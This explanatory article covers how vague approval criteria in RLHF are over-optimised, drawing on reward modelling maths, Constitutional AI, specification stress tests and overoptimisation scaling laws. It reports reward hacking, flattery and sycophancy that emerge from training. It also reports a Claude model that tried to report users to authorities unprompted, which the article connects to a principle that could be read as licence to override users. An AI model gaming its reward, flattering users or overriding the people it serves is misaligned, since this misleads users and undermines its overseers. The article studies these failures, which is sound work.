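# Over-optimisation of vague approval criteria in the fine-tuning of language models

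## How approval becomes a reward in fine-tuning

Developers of chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on approval. The approval may come from a paid rater who picks the better of two answers, a user who clicks thumbs-up, or another AI system that judges an answer harmless. The developer turns these judgements into a number, the reward, and trains the model further to raise it. The criterion may be a single word, such as "helpful" or "playful", so competent judges can disagree about many answers. Heavy training on such a vague criterion can keep raising the reward after the answers have stopped improving. Researchers call this over-optimisation, and it has led to flattery, padding and unwanted verbal habits.

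The problem is a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how this usually happens in language models. Early in training, a high score goes along with real quality, but under stronger optimisation pressure the score comes to depend mainly on superficial features that often accompany quality. It is easiest to see where a loose standard enters by following one word, "helpful", from raters' instructions to the changes it makes in a model.

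### From a word to a choice

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), given the text so far. Pre-training sets those probabilities by having the model predict the next token across a very large body of text, much of it from the internet. This makes the model good at continuing text, but Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token of a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Developers try to close this gap with fine-tuning, which is further training on far less data. Researchers call the model being fine-tuned a policy, meaning a source of answers, each with a probability that training can shift.

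The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the standard procedure into three stages. The language model first learns to imitate good example answers. People then compare answers it has produced, and a separate reward model learns to predict their choices. Finally, training adjusts the language model so that its answers score well with the reward model.

OpenAI's 2022 version, which turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, relied on about 40 contractors. They wrote example answers to some prompts, and for others they ranked four to nine of the model's answers from best to worst. While they labelled the training data, OpenAI had them put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. The definition of helpfulness that Ouyang and colleagues published comes from the instructions for the final evaluation, which reversed that priority. By this definition, a helpful answer follows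 the user's intention, helps solve the task, uses clear language, doesn't ramble, and answers the question the user meant to ask even if they mis-asked it. In borderline cases, contractors were to imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant, and to use their best judgment. These cases therefore depended on the contractor's taste, not that of the user who had written the prompt. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

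Anthropic left its criteria even more loosely defined. In April 2022, Bai, Jones and colleagues reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that they had largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions to define 'helpfulness' and 'harmfulness'". Crowdworkers chatted with the model, saw two answers at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be as useful as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. They vetted workers by how well they wrote and did not filter them by agreement. At one point, roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data.

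When Bai and colleagues later compared the crowdworkers' choices with their own, they agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. Although the workers had been told that lying isn't helpful, they often preferred answers containing broken web links. This was one early project, but the practice may persist. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) describes annotators who are asked "which output is better", typically with limited instructions.

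### From choices to a number

Raters cannot keep up with a policy in training. Anthropic's runs drew on some 500,000 prompts, and the policy's answers to them keep changing as training proceeds. The reward model stands in for the raters by giving every new answer a score, r. Developers usually tie the scores to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between their scores:

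P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73% chance that a rater picks A. A gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of zero gives 50%. Adding ten points to both scores leaves the chance unchanged, so a score has meaning only relative to another score. The formula can also be used to calculate the gap from raters' choices. If 63 raters in 100 choose A, the gap is 0.53; if 95 do, it is 2.94.

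Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores the chosen answer 1 point higher than the other, the loss is 0.31. If it scores the chosen answer 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31, so errors change the parameters more than correct predictions do. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 such pairs.

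Raters choose between answers without giving a reason, so the data don't show whether they liked an answer for its accuracy, its length or its friendly opening. The choice may also hide how strongly the rater felt, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes. Anthropic's interface asked raters how strong each preference was, but the researchers used this only to discard the weakest preferences and counted the rest equally. The reward model also learns the same gap of 0.53 whether a 63% majority for A comes from raters who all lean slightly towards A or from two camps with firm and opposite ideas of what "helpful" means.

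### From the number to a changed model

In the last stage the policy writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. This is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Its objective, in the form that Wang and colleagues give, is to find the policy that maximises

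expected reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting model)

The expected reward is the average score across the prompts and the policy's answers to them. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. To calculate it, divide each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, then average the logarithm of this ratio over answers sampled from the policy. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. The coefficient β determines how heavily the objective penalises this divergence.

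Ouyang and colleagues added this penalty to limit over-optimisation of the reward model, with β at 0.02. If training has made an answer 100 times as likely as before, the logarithm of that ratio is about 4.6, and the answer's reward must be 0.09 higher to offset the penalty. That is a small difference, equivalent to raters picking the answer over its rival 52% of the time. Bai and colleagues set their coefficient at 0.001 and thought that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary".

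The policy that would maximise the objective exactly shows how much a small β matters. It gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β). If A and B are the only possible answers, equally likely at the start, and 63 of 100 raters prefer A, then with β at 1 this policy gives answer A 63% of the time, matching the split among the raters. With β at 0.02, the odds in favour of A are several hundred billion to one. Real training stops well short of this optimum, so the figure shows only the direction of the pressure. That direction is worrying for a loose criterion, because a mild majority among people who disagree can be enough to make one way of answering nearly universal.

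The reward term uses the Bradley–Terry score, which expresses the odds that an answer wins a comparison rather than how much it helps the user. Bai and colleagues remark in passing that there is no good reason to use this score directly as the reward, but they followed earlier work in doing so for simplicity.

### Approval from users and from AI judges

Paid raters are expensive, and their priorities may differ from those of the people who use the product, so Meta tried using feedback from users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to estimate the probability that a user of the Meta AI chatbot would react to an answer with a heart. Only about 0.1% of messages receive one, so the researchers raised the share to 10% in their training set of a million examples to give the model enough positive cases to learn from.

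Nobody states a criterion in this case. Han and colleagues chose the heart as their signal because it is common enough, clearly positive, and associated with users coming back. Users whose share of hearts was ten percentage points higher on their first day had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. Han and colleagues concede that choosing such signals often begins with "vibes". Users gave hearts mostly in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and often to end a chat warmly. They rarely gave one to a refusal, even a valid one, so the reward model gave valid refusals lower scores. Across ten versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts in subsequent live tests. This is strong evidence that the model predicts hearts, but weaker evidence that it predicts what users would want on reflection.

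The remaining source of approval is another model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, December 2022) introduced the best-known version, in which Anthropic replaced human verdicts on harmlessness with those of a language model working from a short list of written principles, the "constitution".

1. The researchers take a model trained only to be helpful and give it about 183,000 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.
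2. They ask the model to criticise its own answer in the light of a principle drawn at random, and then to rewrite the answer. They repeat this with fresh principles until they have four revisions for each prompt.
3. They fine-tune a pre-trained model on the revisions, with ordinary helpful answers mixed in.
4. The resulting model writes two answers to each harmful prompt. A judge model receives both as a multiple-choice question, together with another randomly drawn principle.
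5. The researchers record the probability that the judge assigns to each option. They combine these AI verdicts on harmlessness with about 135,000 human comparisons for helpfulness and train one reward model on the mixture.
6. Reinforcement learning against that reward model proceeds as in RLHF.

The constitution held 16 principles for each phase, which the researchers say they chose in an ad hoc way. Under one of them, the judge must pick what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Unlike tens of thousands of private choices, such a principle is open to inspection, but the model still has to decide what it means in each case. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) locates this interpretation at two points, the critique and the choice between answers.

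AI judges can also be overconfident. When Bai and colleagues had the judge reason step by step before choosing, it almost always chose one option with near certainty, and the policy trained on those judgements drifted towards extreme answers. They therefore limited every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this caps the target reward gap between any two answers at about 0.4.

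The rubric is a newer form of written standard. It is a list of criteria, weighted by importance, that a judge uses to score a single answer. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, generates a rubric for each question and has a language model score the report on every criterion.

### Several signals in one reward

Developers seldom rely on one signal. *DEEPRUBRIC* weights the rubric at 0.5, format and citation quality at 0.2 each, and use of the search tool at 0.1. A gain of 0.1 on the rubric therefore adds 0.05 to the reward, as does a gain of 0.25 on format. If formatting is easier to improve, training will increase the reward that way. Meta's experiment likewise held helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and tried the heart signal at 0, 0.1 and 0.3, with a separate set of prompts for each. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward to offset the heart signal's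 bias against refusals, because filtering the data had barely helped.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the fullest public account from a large developer of how approval becomes a reward. After pre-training, the company fine-tunes a model on ideal answers written by people or existing models, then runs reinforcement learning with reward signals from several sources. These signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and in line with the company's published statement of intended behaviour, and whether users like them. OpenAI writes that the signals and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. It had just withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in which a new signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had helped to weaken the influence of the main signal.

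Developers repeat this process. In 2022, Anthropic was already collecting new comparisons and retraining its reward models roughly every week, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes production systems in which developers keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models. A standard that raters apply loosely in one round can therefore shape the answers that raters see in the next.

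A developer can also take its standard of approval from an existing reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published recipe for fine-tuning, uses the reward from an open model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and subtracts a penalty proportional to the answer's length. The prompts come from conversations that Anthropic's crowdworkers held in 2022, but the training does not use the crowdworkers' verdicts, because the reward model scores each new answer. The people and models behind Skywork's training data had therefore mostly set the recipe's standard for a good answer.

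In mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program to check the answer or run the code instead of relying on approval. Most conversation has no such check, and rubrics and AI judges have spread there. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that, for tasks that are hard to verify, DeepSeek-V4 combines rubric-guided training data with a generative reward model, which produces its judgment as text. The survey adds that developers often document such practices only in part, so the rubrics' weights and exact wording usually remain unknown. For GLM-5, it lists the criteria applied to chat and role-playing data: instruction following, expressiveness, creativity, coherence, and consistency over long dialogues. A judge can often check whether an answer followed an instruction, but whether it was expressive or creative depends on the judge's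 taste, much as "helpful" did for the crowdworkers of 2022.

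## What makes an approval criterion vague

An approval criterion is vague if it leaves enough to judgement that competent raters can apply it carefully and still disagree about a substantial share of answers. Disagreements that arise because a rater misread an answer do not count. Vagueness comes in degrees. Raters will hardly ever disagree about whether an answer is "under 100 words", but they will sometimes disagree about whether it is "concise" and often about whether it is "tasteful".

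Agreement rates give only a rough idea of how vague a criterion is. OpenAI's contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time in 2022. If they always agreed on the clear pairs of answers and picked at random on the unclear ones, agreeing on half of those, then 54% of the pairs were unclear. The true share is lower if carelessness caused some of the disagreement, and higher if shared tastes led the contractors to the same answer where their instructions allowed either. Telling these possibilities apart requires looking at the criterion itself.

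### Four ways to leave a choice open

A single word such as "playful" can have borderline cases. A limerick about tax returns is playful and a table of tax rates isn't, but competent judges could disagree about a sober explanation with one dry aside. Another example, from He and colleagues, is "minimize harm". A model could take this to cover only physical harm, or harm to feelings and reputations as well, and it might switch unpredictably between the two readings.

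Principles can also conflict. Buyl and colleagues compare the replies "Take an aspirin" and "See a doctor" under the principles of being helpful and referring people to experts. The aspirin reply is more helpful, but the other does more to involve an expert. A judge who understands both principles may still not know which should take priority.

Sometimes no principle bears on the choice, as when a rater with those same two principles has to choose between two equally apt names for a cat. The rater must usually pick one anyway, and the reward model is trained on that pick.

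Finally, a signal can be precise even when what it measures is unclear. Meta could tell whether a user had clicked the heart, but the click did not show what the user loved, which may have been the advice, the sympathetic tone or the end of a pleasant chat. Counting clicks more carefully would not remove this uncertainty.

These cases call for different repairs. A definition or a few examples may settle a borderline word, but resolving a conflict between principles requires ranking them, and interpreting a heart reaction requires asking the user what it meant.

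Real wordings often combine several of these faults. Collective Constitutional AI, an exercise in which about 1,000 American adults proposed and voted on principles for an Anthropic model, produced the phrases "most acceptable" and "most worthwhile", which He and colleagues criticise. "Acceptable" normally describes a minimum standard, so it offers little help in ranking two answers that both meet it. It also leaves open who must find the answer acceptable, just as "worthwhile" leaves open what purpose the answer should serve, so two judges could rank answers by entirely different standards.

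The criterion "more harmless" specifies what to compare, but not how to weigh unlike harms, such as a small risk of injury and a near-certain insult, or how to choose between two harmless answers. Buyl and colleagues argue that a judge needs less discretion to decide which answer better follows "don't help with illegal activity". That seems right, though laws differ between countries and users don't always say where they live.

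The criterion "playful" has borderline cases, and it can conflict with clarity or with the mood of a user who has just had bad news. It also does not specify how often answers should be playful, or whether the model may repeat a joke across conversations. A rater who sees one answer at a time can approve a joke without knowing that the model has used it in many other answers.

### How often written principles settle a choice

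Buyl and colleagues measured how often a list of principles leaves the choice between two answers to the judge. They call this latitude alignment discretion. For every pair of answers, they recorded whether each principle supported one answer, the other or neither, and then sorted the pairs into three classes:

- Consensus: at least one principle supports one of the answers, and no principle supports the other.
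- Conflict: each answer has the support of at least one principle.
- Indifference: no principle supports either answer.

The researchers took the 21 principles from the starting list for Collective Constitutional AI, among them "be helpful", "avoid harm" and "protect free speech". They applied these to two public datasets of human choices about safety, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's 2022 data, with 2,354 evaluation pairs, and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF, with 16,422. For each principle separately, OpenAI's GPT-4o judged which response followed it more closely, and could answer that neither did. It judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers excluded cases in which the order changed its verdict.

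| | Anthropic's harmlessness data | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 50.7% | 39.1% |
| Conflict | 16.3% | 13.5% |
| Indifference | 33.0% | 47.4% |
| Consensus pairs in which raters chose the other answer | 28.9% | 14.4% |

The paper's text reports conflict in 15–20% of pairs, slightly above the 13.5% in its figure for PKU-SafeRLHF. Indifference was at least twice as common as conflict in both datasets. Combining the table's rows gives a rough measure of how often the principles settled the choice. Raters followed a consensus among the principles in about 36% of all pairs in Anthropic's data and 33% in PKU-SafeRLHF. In the remaining pairs, the principles either failed to determine the choice or pointed to the answer that the raters had rejected.

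Buyl and colleagues call a choice against a consensus arbitrary, which may be unfair to the raters. Neither dataset came with a complete list of the principles behind it, so the researchers had to supply one, and a rater may have had a good reason that wasn't on it. A single principle was also enough to create a consensus if the other 20 were neutral, and GPT-4o may have misjudged some of the pairs. The 28.9% is therefore how often the raters' choices conflicted with this list as GPT-4o applied it, and some unknown part of that is error or whim.

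The same problem affects the scores of AI judges. GPT-4o, which had supplied the verdicts that made up the consensus, went against it in fewer than 1% of cases in either dataset when asked simply which answer was better. This mostly shows that GPT-4o is consistent with itself. In Anthropic's data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went against the consensus in 9.3% of cases and DeepSeek-V3 in 15.6%, but these figures partly measure how closely each model resembles GPT-4o.

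When principles conflict and raters have no ranking to follow, their choices show which principles they put first. Buyl and colleagues calculated how often the human choice agreed with each principle in a conflicting pair. In Anthropic's data, no principle was favoured every time, but raters gave the highest priority to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. They gave the lowest to being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech, as one might expect from data about harmlessness.

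In one conversation, a user asked how to convince a friend of atheism. The rater chose a reply about how belief in God might be good for the friend, which fitted the principles "balance both sides" and "avoid harm". The rejected reply, a question about how the user wanted to persuade the friend, fitted "be helpful" and "be obedient". Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the same reply as the rater, while DeepSeek-V3 chose the other. Anyone who judges such a case also decides how much weight to give one principle against another.

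A reward model can learn these priorities without anyone writing them down. Buyl and colleagues compared rankings of the principles on a scale from 0% (the same order) to 100% (the reverse order). Two reward models that they trained on Anthropic's data differed from the human ranking by only 14.3% and 20.5%. The language models they then trained against those reward models differed from it by 71.2% and 43.9%, and had hardly changed from before training. The model at 71.2% also went against a consensus 67% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice, so it may simply have been bad at choosing between two answers. The result is therefore better evidence about the reward models than about what the language models had learned.

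### Why principles need interpretation

Buyl and colleagues take their idea of discretion from legal philosophy, especially H. L. A. Hart and Ronald Dworkin. Hart argued that general terms have an "open texture". A ban on vehicles in a park clearly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers roller skates or a toy car. In Hart's view, the rule doesn't determine the answer in such cases, so the judge has to choose. Legislators can add definitions, but they can't foresee every object someone will bring into the park.

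Dworkin distinguished rules from principles. A rule either applies to a case or doesn't, while a principle has a "dimension of weight", meaning that it can lose to another principle in one case and still be valid. He also denied that judges are free to choose when no rule settles a case, because principles still bind them and even a hard case may have a right answer. If Hart is right, two raters who disagree about a borderline joke may both have applied "playful" correctly, whereas if Dworkin is right, one of them may have weighed the considerations badly, even if nobody can prove it. The reward is the same on either view, because it depends on the verdict and not on whether a right answer exists.

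Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, reaches a similar position through hermeneutics, the philosophy of interpretation. He argues that a clearly worded principle can still leave open which features of a case matter, how broadly to read the principle and how much weight to give it against others. Following the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he holds that what a principle requires becomes definite only in relation to a case, and that people don't first settle its meaning and then apply it mechanically. Longer lists don't solve this problem, because someone still has to decide which items apply and which prevail.

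Razeghi takes his evidence about preference data from Buyl and colleagues, so his paper doesn't independently confirm how often the gap occurs. His thesis also applies to every criterion to some extent. Even "under 100 words" requires deciding whether a hyphenated term is one word or two. The need for interpretation alone therefore can't explain why judges have so much more trouble with "playful" than with a word limit. Explaining that difference also requires knowing how many cases each wording leaves open and how much the result depends on them.

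More practically, Razeghi argues that a dataset of fixed answers can't show how often a model would ask a question, offer a tentative answer, refuse or give limited help when a request is unclear, because the model didn't write the answers. Each of these responses is a different way of applying the model's principles. Razeghi bounds the error from using fixed answers by the total variation distance between the model's answers and the dataset's, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two assign to any set of answers. If a model's own answers are very unlike those in the dataset, a good result on the dataset gives little assurance about its behaviour in use.

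Vague wording can still be useful. Lawyers contrast rules, such as a speed limit of 30, with standards, such as "drive with reasonable care". The speed limit is easier to enforce, but the standard also covers fog, ice and a child running after a ball. "Avoid harm" likewise covers dangers that nobody foresaw when drawing up a list of forbidden topics. He et al. accept this argument and add a political one: people who disagree about the details can often agree on a text that allows more than one reading.

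They reply that a standard is only as good as the institutions around it. Agencies turn broad statutes into detailed regulations. Courts follow precedent, higher courts correct lower ones, and a court may strike down a criminal law that is too vague to guide anyone. Constitutional AI, as Anthropic first described it, had no equivalent way to review how the judge model interpreted a principle. Buyl and colleagues add that precedent develops case by case, which leaves time to correct a bad interpretation, whereas a deployed model can repeat one across millions of conversations.

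He and colleagues offer a possible example. One of Anthropic's principles favoured the response that was "less risky for humanity in the long run", which a model could interpret as permission to override individual users for the general good. Anthropic later reported that Claude Opus 4 sometimes tried to report users to the authorities when it detected serious wrongdoing, although the company had not explicitly asked for this. The researchers concede that it is difficult to show that the principle caused this behaviour. The defence of standards is strongest for situations that nobody could have foreseen, and weaker when a developer leaves open a conflict that comes up every day.

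### Testing a detailed specification

Developers set out how a model should behave in model specifications, which combine broad principles with specific rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for cases that these specifications fail to settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a catalogue of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. In one request, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The researchers also wrote versions in which the user strongly favours one of the values, bringing the total to more than 410,000 scenarios.

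Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and placed the twelve answers on that scale. The researchers measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores, using the larger of the results for the two values. They called disagreement high at 1.5 or above, which requires at least two models to be three or more points apart. In a diverse set of 300,000 scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial divergence across most of the models. The researchers had designed the scenarios to force a conflict, so this share does not measure how often conflicts arise in ordinary use.

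Models from different companies may disagree only because their makers want different things, so Zhang and colleagues compared the answers of five OpenAI models with OpenAI's published specification. Three judges (Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and classed each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous. The majority decided whether an answer passed.

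All five models failed this check in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly with one another. When the researchers sorted scenarios by the amount of disagreement, the share rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. If five very different answers all fail, the specification may contain incompatible requirements, because otherwise at least one of the answers should have passed. Even at the high end, at least one answer passed in about nine out of ten scenarios, so outright contradictions seem fairly rare.

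The individual cases include most of the faults described above. OpenAI's instruction to "assume best intentions" conflicted with its safety restrictions when a request could have come from either a legitimate researcher or someone dangerous. For a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, the assessment depended on what counts as an "objective point of view", and the judges faulted both an answer that stressed social equity and one that relied on the market. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the models declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered no alternatives. All the answers passed because the specification gave no basis for ranking a useful refusal above a bare one.

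Agreement between models doesn't prove that a text is clear, because similar training can give them the same habit in a case where two careful readers would disagree. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach of the specification's instruction to present perspectives from any point on the spectrum of opinion, but one could reply that the specification's demand for factual accuracy supports the refusal.

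The three judges also disagreed often. Across 5,000 answers, Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1%, o3 with 35.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro with 36.5%. Pairs of judges agreed between 68% and 77% of the time. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. No judge was consistently the strictest. At a home-schooling parent's request, one answer offered a science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted it because everything in it was true, while Claude 4 Sonnet treated the omission of well-established theories as a failure of accuracy.

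Because the judges disagree, the main result depends heavily on how their votes are counted. If one judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of high-disagreement scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4%. A developer who used these judges to supply a reward would also have to choose how to count their votes, and the specification wouldn't settle that choice.

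He and colleagues found similar disagreement when they tested principles one at a time. They rewrote 56 principles from Claude's constitution as requirements and asked five openly available models whether responses in 1,000 real conversations complied. To measure the disagreement they used Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p(y) log p(y)

where p(y) is the share of judges that return verdict y. With logarithms to base 2, entropy is 0 if all five agree, 0.72 if they split four to one and 0.97 if they split three to two. For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one judge dissented in more than half of the conversations. For "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", the share was above 85%.

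The set-up probably explains part of this. The original principles were used to choose the better of two answers, whereas the rewritten ones required every answer to comply. An ordinary reply about a spreadsheet doesn't indicate a desire for humanity's benefit, so a judge could reasonably class it as a breach or as irrelevant. The wording still leaves a gap, because nothing in the principle limits the conversations to which it applies. The five judges also tended to read principles broadly, but most read "be ethical and moral" more narrowly, so a developer can't assume that a judge will treat every principle the same way.

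Using a single judge would hide disagreement without making the criterion clearer. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (2025) tested language models on questions that divide people, each with two possible stances. The models could give nuanced assessments in open-ended answers but tended to take a side when acting as judges. If a developer turns those verdicts into a reward without recording that people disagree, training will favour whichever side the judge took.

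## How training drifts towards the outward marks of approved answers

When a criterion doesn't settle which of two answers is better, the judge has to choose on some other basis, such as a tidy list, a longer explanation or a warm goodbye. These outward marks often accompany good answers but aren't what makes them good. Even if a mark sways only a few judges in a hundred, reinforcement learning can make the policy produce it routinely. Developers can work out the size of this effect from the objective they give the policy.

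### From a slight preference to a habit

Let p₀(y) be the probability of an answer y under the starting model, and p(y) its probability after training. Written out in full, the expected reward minus the KL penalty is

Σ p(y) r(y) − β Σ p(y) log(p(y) / p₀(y))

where both sums run over all possible answers. At the best possible policy, moving a little probability from one answer to another can't raise the total, so a little extra probability must be worth the same wherever it goes. Differentiating gives that worth as r(y) − β log(p(y)/p₀(y)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging, as *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) does, gives an exponential formula for the best policy:

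p(y) = p₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. In statistical physics this is the Boltzmann distribution, with β in the place of temperature. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers working on fine-tuning largely rediscovered it independently.

Suppose that 1% of the starting model's answers end with a cheerful farewell, which earns 0.2 extra reward, and that answers with and without one otherwise earn the same rewards. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.2 means that raters choose the answer with the farewell 55 times in 100. The odds of a farewell start at 1 to 99, and the formula multiplies them by e^(0.2/β). The table compares the farewell with a real virtue, such as answering the question asked, which also earns 0.2 but starts out in 90% of answers.

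| β | Odds multiplied by | Farewell, starting at 1% | Virtue, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.2% | 91.7% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.9% | 98.5% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 35.5% | 99.8% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |

At a β of 0.1, about 7% of answers would end with a farewell, and at 0.05 about 36% would. At 0.02, the value OpenAI used for InstructGPT, nearly every answer would. These figures are limits, because they describe the optimum, which training may not reach.

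Training multiplies the odds of the virtue and the farewell by the same factor, but a feature already present in 90% of answers can only rise to nearly 100%. At a β of 0.1, the share of answers lacking the virtue falls from 10% to 1.5%. This is an improvement, but a user who already got mostly good answers may not notice it. The same user will notice that farewells have become seven times as common. Training therefore changes a model's manner most visibly by making rare marks more common, even when it strengthens the model's virtues just as much.

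Some virtues are far rarer in the starting model's answers than any outward mark. If the starting model solves a hard problem once in a million attempts, training with a β of 0.1 and one extra point of reward for a correct solution raises that rate to only about 2%. The farewell reaches 7% of answers for a fifth of that reward because the starting model already produced it much more often.

Marks also accumulate. If ten independent marks each appear in 1% of answers and each adds 0.2 to the reward, about 10% of answers carry at least one of them at the start. After training with a β of 0.05, about 99% do. The calculation doesn't depend on what the marks are, so a mention of goblins would spread in the same way as a farewell if it earned the same reward.

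Testing the judge before training may not reveal the problem. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case in which the starting model rarely produces bad answers and the judge scores them slightly above good ones. If 1% of answers are bad, and the judge scores them 0.2 above the good ones when they deserve to be a full point below, its average error on the starting model's answers is only 0.012. An expert who reviews 100 of those answers will find about one bad one. Yet bad answers become the majority after training if 0.2 exceeds 4.6β, where β is the weight of the penalty for departing from the starting model. This happens when β is below about 0.043.

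The researchers also tested this on clinical note writing and a controlled flattery task. Correcting the judge with expert labels on the starting model's answers did not eliminate the reward hacking. It helped more to label answers drawn from a distribution that gives extra weight to rare answers that training might make common.

### The rise and fall of the true score

The formula predicts how far a mark will spread, but not whether the answers get worse overall. Measuring that requires a second score that is not used in training, and collecting enough human verdicts is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human raters. This "gold" model, the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project, defined what counted as a good answer. It labelled 100,000 pairs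 of answers, always marking the one with the higher gold score as preferred. The researchers used 90,000 of these pairs to train smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and then optimised answers against the proxies while tracking both scores.

They optimised with reinforcement learning, in most runs without a KL penalty, and with best-of-n sampling, which samples n answers from the policy and keeps the one the proxy scores highest. Best-of-n involves no training, but it applies a similar pressure. Its divergence from the starting model has a simple formula, log n − (n − 1)/n, which gives about 5.9 for the best of 1,000 answers.

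With both methods the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score R to d, the square root of the KL divergence:

best-of-n: R = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

The coefficient a describes the early gain and b the growing loss. Both differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting value at d = a/b, so a developer who goes twice as far as the peak loses the whole improvement. For reinforcement learning, the improvement is lost at about 2.7 times the peak distance. The researchers fitted the best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000. They concede that the formula for reinforcement learning probably fails near the start, where it implies an infinite slope.

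Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced the loss. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

Later work has found the same pattern in other set-ups. *Direct alignment* methods train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Wang and colleagues report, citing *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), that quality also declines at high divergence with these methods, sometimes before training has gone through the data once. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewarded a policy with a prompted judge's rubric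 scores. The training judge's score climbed to 72%, while a stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and then declined.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much more optimisation a larger dataset can support. They used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. The best gold score each proxy could deliver grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In their theory, the safe amount of divergence grows with the logarithm itself, so ten times as much data supports only about 2.3 more units of divergence. On this account, more data helps, but developers can't expect it to eliminate over-optimisation. The experiments selected and reweighted sampled answers without training a policy, and for the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted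 the results about as well as its square root. The other remedy is to use larger reward models, but *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) notes that this isn't always feasible, since reward models generally start from extensively pre-trained language models.

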